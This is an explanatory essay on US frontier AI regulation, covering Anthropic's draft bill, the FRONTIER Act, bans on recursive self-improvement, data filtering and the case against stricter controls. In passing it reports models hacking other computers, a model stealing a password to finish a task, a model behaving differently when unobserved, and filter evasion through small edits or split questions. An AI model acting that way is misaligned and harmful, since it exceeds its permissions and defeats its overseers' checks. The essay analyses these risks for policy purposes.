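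The court procedure in Anthropic's draft bill is better suited to a dispute that can wait a few months than to a model that is already breaking into other computers, because government lawyers would first have to prove a technical case about a system they might have seen only days before. Anthropic says it will rewrite the wording on state law, which it admits was "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the draft was a translation of the company's published proposals and left out some things the company would like to see in law.

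A licensing requirement would make developers get permission before a dangerous training run, rather than leaving the government to discover the danger in time. No law in force in the EU or the United States requires such a licence.

### Limits on AI that builds better AI

In recursive self-improvement, a model would design and train a more capable successor, which would then do the same. The developer's AI capabilities might improve faster than auditors could report on them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a full version might arrive in 2027, according to Hashim. Deepfake laws do not cover this process because it could happen entirely inside one company without producing an image.

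The AI Act names models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk but does not limit them. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has useful provisions on automated AI research and improves on the FRONTIER Act in this area. The White House commitment has no specific limit on such research.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

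Even the narrower ban would be hard to define. Programmers already use AI to write the code that trains the next model, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop ordinary work. If the ban applied only when no human was involved, a company could easily avoid it by having someone click "approve" every hour. A workable rule might limit how much computing power a model can use for experiments before people review the results, but a regulator would then need access to the company's computer logs.

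### Practices that carry over

Developers of image generators have learned some things that also help with more dangerous models, and the best example is cleaning the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it the subject again. It could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so cleaning the data would be less effective for a model with access to a search engine.

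Refusal training and user monitoring work on similar principles whether a user asks for a fake nude or a nerve agent. Small edits got past Grok's filters, and someone seeking information about weapons can similarly split a dangerous question into 20 harmless-looking ones. Monitoring the same account over several weeks gives a better chance of detecting either tactic.

Recognising a dangerous answer is the hard part. Only a few specialists can tell whether a page of laboratory instructions would work, and testing the instructions would be dangerous. Pictures of naked women are easier to label because most people can recognise them, so a developer can hire thousands of people to do it.

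These practices are also based on the assumption that harm comes from the user. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might still steal a password to finish a harmless task after working alone for two days. To guard against this, a company has to monitor the model's own actions, restrict what it can access, and test whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. Engineers who build deepfake filters would have some relevant skills, but most of this work would be new to them.

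### The case against stricter controls

The commitment Trump signed relies on external auditors to do inspections, yet he opposes new legislation partly because he thinks outsiders would find such complex models very hard to inspect. Inspection is hard, but if auditors can check a company's controls under a voluntary agreement, a legal duty would not make the task technically harder. It would also give them a right to records that the company might prefer to withhold.

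According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI were already obsolete. A statute with fixed technical tests would probably become obsolete too, which is a reason to let an agency update the tests. Nat Purser of AVERI makes this argument against Anthropic's draft, which would block many state laws without creating a federal system that could evolve. The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve the problem. The Under Secretary could rewrite the requirements for frameworks and raise the compute and revenue thresholds, but could not lower the thresholds. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

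Supporters of light regulation also worry about cost and competition. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act provides oversight without undermining American innovation, and the Act's tiers leave most companies out. A very large developer has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so an assessment costing $20 million a year would add at most 0.6% to its spending. Delay would be a bigger burden, particularly if a Chinese competitor used the time to catch up. An American law can't stop a laboratory in China from training a model for its own use. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely an accident is and whether a few weeks of testing would prevent one.

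Anthropic has a more specific reason to fear a strong halting power, because the government had already used export controls to make it withdraw Fable 5. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz as saying that the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The fear has some basis, because under the FRONTIER Act a court could not review the evidence for a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A company that earned $20 billion a year from one model could lose about $2.5 billion in 45 days, even if the Secretary then dropped the case.

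But the bill would limit the government in ways that current law doesn't. The Secretary would have to give reasons, hold a hearing if the company wanted one and notify Congress within three days. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though an official with a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners, might still be able to. Anthropic's draft avoids the abuse by making any action slow, including justified action. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary act at once but have a judge briefly review the evidence within a week or two.

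A libertarian might prefer to see how self-regulation works first. Voluntary standards are quick to adopt and easy to change. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, Cato Institute, 2026) calls the White House framework "in many ways a positive step" but acknowledges unanswered questions. *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (CBS News, 2026) describes the controls as a response to growing calls for tighter guardrails. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said they were only a start.

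According to Duball, the New York Times reported that same week that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack, in which the claimants argue that it can't excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The competitors who signed the commitment have good reason to keep it while doing so is easy. But when a rival is about to release a better model, only conscience and reputation will stop a company that wants to skip a test.
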